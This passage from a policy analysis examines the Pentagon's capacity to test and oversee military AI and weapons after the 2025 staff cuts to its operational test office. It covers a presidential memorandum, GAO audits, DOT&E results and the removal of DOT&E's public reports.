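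The presidential memorandum also requires testing, and one of its provisions could help testers a great deal. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that forces depend on. The provision also covers disabling a system, so its drafters may have been thinking mainly of disputes with vendors. But a vendor that needs approval to change a model must keep the approved version fixed until the government agrees, so the memorandum in effect requires a frozen baseline for commercial AI. Its value depends on what counts as a material change, which the memorandum doesn't define. A vendor might regard a small adjustment to a model's safety training as immaterial, even if it changed how the model answered questions about targets.

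The memorandum set several deadlines that bear on testing:

- Within 90 days, or by early September, the Pentagon had to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and it must now review the directive every year.
- Within the same period, White House officials had to draw up a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.
- Within 120 days, or by early October, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

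It isn't clear whether the agencies met these deadlines, and some of the test methods may be classified.

Kane and Chaudhry criticize the memorandum for not naming an office responsible for assurance or directing money to it. This is partly unfair, because the memorandum assigns the Pentagon's share of the work on test methods to the director of the National Security Agency. But it doesn't assign anyone to apply those methods to every new model, and the agency may not have the staff to do so.

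The January strategy set a deadline of 9 July for initial demonstrations of its seven projects. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed it and had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August. However, at least one project, the GenAI.mil service for staff, had been running since December 2025. The demonstrations could have provided early evidence from real users about whether the faster approach worked.

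### What the September instruction requires

*Accelerated Mission Software* partly fills the gap that the 2024 AI manual left. It covers commercial software as well as the Pentagon's own, so its rules on benchmarking before deployment and monitoring afterwards apply to vendors' models. The organisation using a model must also assess the risks of each use.

These requirements are useful, and a 30-day deadline does not remove them. But the organisation that wants the capability also chooses the benchmarks and decides whether the results are good enough. The AI rules don't name an outside tester to check that judgement, though the instruction's general rules on operational testing still apply. An intelligence office could satisfy the rule with a benchmark on summarising reports and then use the model to compare targets, unless someone treated that as a new capability.

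Teams that use AI to write or test software must also record the models, versions and significant data sets involved, which would help investigators trace a fault to a particular model. Extending the rule to every AI capability would help even more, because after a bad strike investigators first need to know which version was running.

The instruction allows Pentagon organisations to request an exception through an online portal but doesn't set out what would justify one. Its reference list includes the 2024 manual on testing software but not the one on testing AI. Benchmarks must follow the department's "AI policy and guidance", which could include the AI manual, but a program office that reads only the instruction may not learn that the manual exists.

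### Who will do the evaluating

GAO's October 2026 report suggests that the Pentagon has too few people for this work. The CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorized responsible-AI positions by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The office was unlikely to fill the rest while it reorganized, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the audit.

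The Pentagon's council for coordinating responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because, officials said, they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. The lapse began more than a year before the January strategy, so the new emphasis on speed cannot have caused it. But the lapse left the Pentagon poorly prepared for faster deployment. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 responsible-AI plan were still incomplete.

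GAO also asked ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. The Marine Corps said responsible-AI tools were not available in its classified environment, and the eight vendors' models are going onto classified networks. Ten examples can't represent the whole department, and some of the answers may predate the September instruction. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage.

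Contracts could make up for some of this shortage by requiring vendors to share test results, give early access to new models and keep old versions available. But GAO found in a separate report that the Pentagon was one of four agencies not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. These lessons could have included contract terms on testing and data rights. Even if one office negotiates good access for its testers, another may have to start from nothing with the same vendor.

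*Governance as a “Blocker”* raises particular concern about the contracting workforce, which has shrunk through retirements, buyouts and layoffs. It notes that the January strategy makes "model objectivity" a primary buying criterion without giving contracting officers a way to measure it. The strategy also requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model, which the article argues shifts responsibility for managing risk from the vendor to the government. The Pentagon has a reasonable case for deciding how to use a lawful product. But if a vendor's restrictions no longer keep a model away from tasks it does badly, the Pentagon has to identify those tasks itself.

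Kane and Chaudhry take a position between the department and the law article: they think the Pentagon was right to remove barriers and now needs the staff, policies and equipment to evaluate what it adopts. Otherwise, they expect AI to remain confined to a few enthusiastic offices. Their argument should also appeal to supporters of the strategy, because an office that can't tell whether a model is reliable has good reason not to adopt it. The evidence about staffing supports their view more than the idea that testing rules were the main obstacle.

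Congress has shown some interest in adding that capacity. Both Armed Services Committees' versions of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization bill called for teams drawn from across the department to manage, oversee and assess AI models, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University. If the requirement became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it, but the teams would still need money and qualified people.

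## The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office

The Pentagon cut staff at the office that checks whether weapons work in combat before it set its 30-day target for new AI models. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to keep only 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within a week. The office has since regained some civilian positions, but it has fewer people per program than before the order.

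### What the order changed

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth signed the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly. The order put the office's senior executives on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the Director's duties. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

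Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Most of that would have had to come from contracts, because cutting the 76 civilian jobs would have saved only $19 million a year if each had cost $250,000. The office had between 100 and 200 contract staff, many from non-profit research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025).

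Published figures for the size of the cut differ depending on whether they count authorized or filled positions. Military Times (2026) used a GAO review's count of authorized positions, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also reported how many of those were filled.

| Before | After | Cut | What the figures count | Reported by |
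|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 30 | 76% | Authorized civilian positions, including vacancies | Military Times |
| 106 | 30 | 72% | Filled civilian positions before, authorized positions after | Breaking Defense |
| 94 | 45 | 52% | 82 civilians and 12 military staff before, 30 and 15 after | Military Times |

The two counts of working civilians, 106 and 82, differ by 24. Some of those 24 may have been staff on loan from the services, since the order sent such staff back. Some articles put the total after the cut at 46 because they count the one remaining senior executive separately, although the order seems to include that person among the 30 civilians.

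By January 2026 the office had 45 authorized civilian positions, which isn't the same 45 as in the table because it excludes military staff. According to GAO, the cyber assessment program was back to nine of its former ten positions, but the land warfare group had only five of 19.

Several officials suspected that the order was motivated by the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence system. Bertrand, in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, cites unnamed officials who said the office had put the system on its oversight list a few weeks earlier. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any connection and said the aim was to remove redundancies. The timing fits the officials' suspicion, but no public document confirms it. The Pentagon hasn't published the internal review, so outsiders can't check its stated reason.

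### GAO's June 2026 review

Between January and June 2026, GAO examined the reorganization. Its auditors compared staffing data from before and after the order, reviewed documents, and interviewed officials from the test office, the Deputy Secretary's office and the Pentagon's personnel service.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons programs, told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare. Ending the contracts also cut off access to test data for about two months, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the data.

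The office also lost its senior executive deputy directors, who ranked roughly equal to two-star generals. Action officers took on the deputies' work alongside their own. A junior official with the same evidence may find it harder to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate.

The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, gives lower figures, 251 and 152, possibly because the public list leaves out classified programs.

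The removal of 90 programs from the list doesn't necessarily mean that they all lost scrutiny, because some had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The office dropped the rest because it decided that it no longer needed to oversee them. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the programs dropped from operational test oversight included a new assault aircraft that the Army was trying to field faster.

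The workload per position grew even though the office shortened its list. Before the order, the office had about two programs for each authorized civilian position (265/126). In June 2025, before it shortened the list, it had 30 positions and more than eight programs for each (251/30). After it shortened the list and regained 15 positions, it had nearly four (173/45). These ratios are rough because they count administrative staff but not military staff or contractors.

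GAO's evidence about the effects of the cuts is weaker than its evidence about their size. Much of the evidence about effects comes from action officers, who know the work best but also have an interest in a larger office. GAO doesn't list interviews with program offices or the services' test agencies, which might have described the old office as slow or repetitive. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any that had.

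### The middle-tier pathway

Action officers also worried that the services could avoid operational testing by using the middle tier of acquisition, a purchasing route for rapid prototyping and fielding that skips many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

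This worry has a legal basis. Section 139 of the U.S. Code requires the Director to monitor and review all operational testing in the department. But the law that bars full production before an operational test applies to major programs, so a middle-tier effort may be able to reach troops without a test for the Director to review.

GAO did not report that any service had chosen the pathway for this reason. The services have good reasons to use it for weapons they need quickly, and some of the other 95 efforts may be too small to need the office's attention. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of these efforts.

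### What the fiscal 2025 test results can show

In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. It called these results comparable to those of the previous nine years. It also approved 87 test plans and published 43 reports, so it was still doing much of its work.

The causes DOT&E listed for inadequate testing included fielding systems early without an operational test, and testing systems that were not representative of those in the field. A program can cause the second problem by changing its software after a test, but the difference can also be in the hardware. DOT&E also listed poor simulations, insufficient data and the limits of test ranges. It did not give a count for each cause.

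The results for the weapons themselves look worse than usual in two respects and better in a third. The last column of the table below gives the chance of a result at least as far from the earlier average, in the same direction, if nothing had changed and the systems' results were independent of one another.

| Finding | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–24 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) | 21% |
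| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) | 6% |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) | 12% |

None of these differences is good evidence of a trend. A result of 4 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 69%. The systems also differ each year and aren't a random sample of American weapons. A year with several immature systems would produce poor results even if testing and procurement had stayed the same.

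The figures are even less useful for judging the cuts. Fiscal 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025, so nearly eight months of it had passed when Hegseth signed the order. Later figures will also be hard to interpret. If the office finds fewer faults in 2027, the weapons may have improved, or the remaining staff may have missed more.

### The reports leave the public website

On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. It moved the reports to a network that requires a military access card. Amy Henninger, by then the Director, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg.

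The Pentagon removed the links because an adversary could use AI to combine scattered, unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* This is a reasonable concern, since current models can quickly search thousands of pages for connections. But removing the links does little to protect old reports, which foreign intelligence services had years to copy. Many files were still on the Pentagon's site in mid-August for anyone who knew the address, and POGO has published an archive.

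The argument is stronger for future reports, but the law already lets the Director protect sensitive details by putting them in a classified report, as long as Congress also receives an unrestricted version. POGO argues that a separate law requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website, so the removal appears to be illegal.

Outsiders would lose a lot without these reports, which are the main public source on the missing test of Kessel Run's software and on the F-35's faulty releases. By law, they must also include an assessment of the year's waivers of testing requirements, which should cover any that the Barrier Removal Board grants. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon will publish the next report.

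### Congress's response

Congress had begun to resist the cuts before the reports disappeared. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. Responsible Statecraft reported that the administration nevertheless proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. Congress also asked for a report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office missed the 60-day deadline and still hadn't submitted it by May 2026.

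On 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the reports. Their letter contained 26 questions and set a deadline of 26 August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They requested any analysis behind the $300 million estimate and asked why programs had left the oversight list. No public reply seems to have followed, and Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) doesn't mention one.

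Moore, a House member from Utah, proposed an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill that would write a faster hiring procedure for the office into permanent law. Congress had not enacted the bill by mid-July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

### The case for a smaller office

The services still run operational tests through their own test agencies. The Pentagon said the cuts would give the services "greater trust", remove duplication and return the office to the role Congress intended. Hegseth's order did not change the office's legal role, including the Director's independence and access to test data.

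Some of the duplication was probably real. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back "might make some sense". He called its work valuable but burdensome. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. When two organizations ask a program for the same data in different formats, removing one request saves time without losing evidence.

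But some overlap is deliberate. Each service's testers work for the service that wants the weapon, so a second review is useful even when it uses the same data. William LaPlante, the former acquisition chief who described the bomb that failed in Ukraine, said the office was needed to "keep people honest". He doubted that the Air Force's test agency had enough influence on its own to get faults fixed.

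Hegseth made a broader case in November 2025, when he said the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That trade makes sense if a program buys an unfinished weapon early and troops would otherwise have nothing. It is a weaker reason to cut operational testing, because commanders use those tests to find out how large the operational risk is.

The evidence so far supports the claim that the remaining staff have more work and less expertise. The Pentagon has not published an account of the savings, and some costs may have moved to the services. It also has not shown that weapons now reach troops sooner. A large gain in speed seems unlikely, since GAO had found that testing was not the main cause of delay in major programs. The critics' most serious claim, that the cuts will send faulty weapons into combat, may take years to confirm or refute.

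### Fewer testers and faster releases

Some weaknesses in military testing predate the 2025 order. While the office still had its full staff, Kessel Run fielded software without a dedicated operational test, and the F-35 program rushed its testers.

Losing people did cause other problems. The order to end contracts led directly to the two-month loss of test data. The F-35's cyber testers, a separate team from the office's own, also fell further behind after losing staff.

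Suppose a program has a test team that can examine four releases a year, and budget cuts halve the team's capacity.

| Team's capacity | Share tested at 2 releases a year | Share tested at 12 releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Four releases a year | 100% | 33% |
| Two releases a year | 100% | 17% |

At the slow pace, the cut seems harmless because the team had spare capacity. If the program also speeds up, the share of versions tested falls from 100% to 17%. Restoring the staff would raise it only to 33%, so the program would also need faster methods, such as automated tests and full tests of selected versions.

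Those methods also need skilled people to decide which releases require a full test, whether a simulator is accurate enough, and whether automated results are realistic enough to count as evidence. The contractors who left included many of the office's specialists in this kind of analysis. The office also eliminated its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which may make it harder to extend the 2024 AI testing manual to generative models.

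DOT&E wrote in its annual report that measuring the performance and risk of AI systems requires expertise in software integration and data analysis. The office planned to study which skills were missing after recent cuts to the Pentagon's testing workforce. In June 2026 it was still analysing its own staffing and workload.
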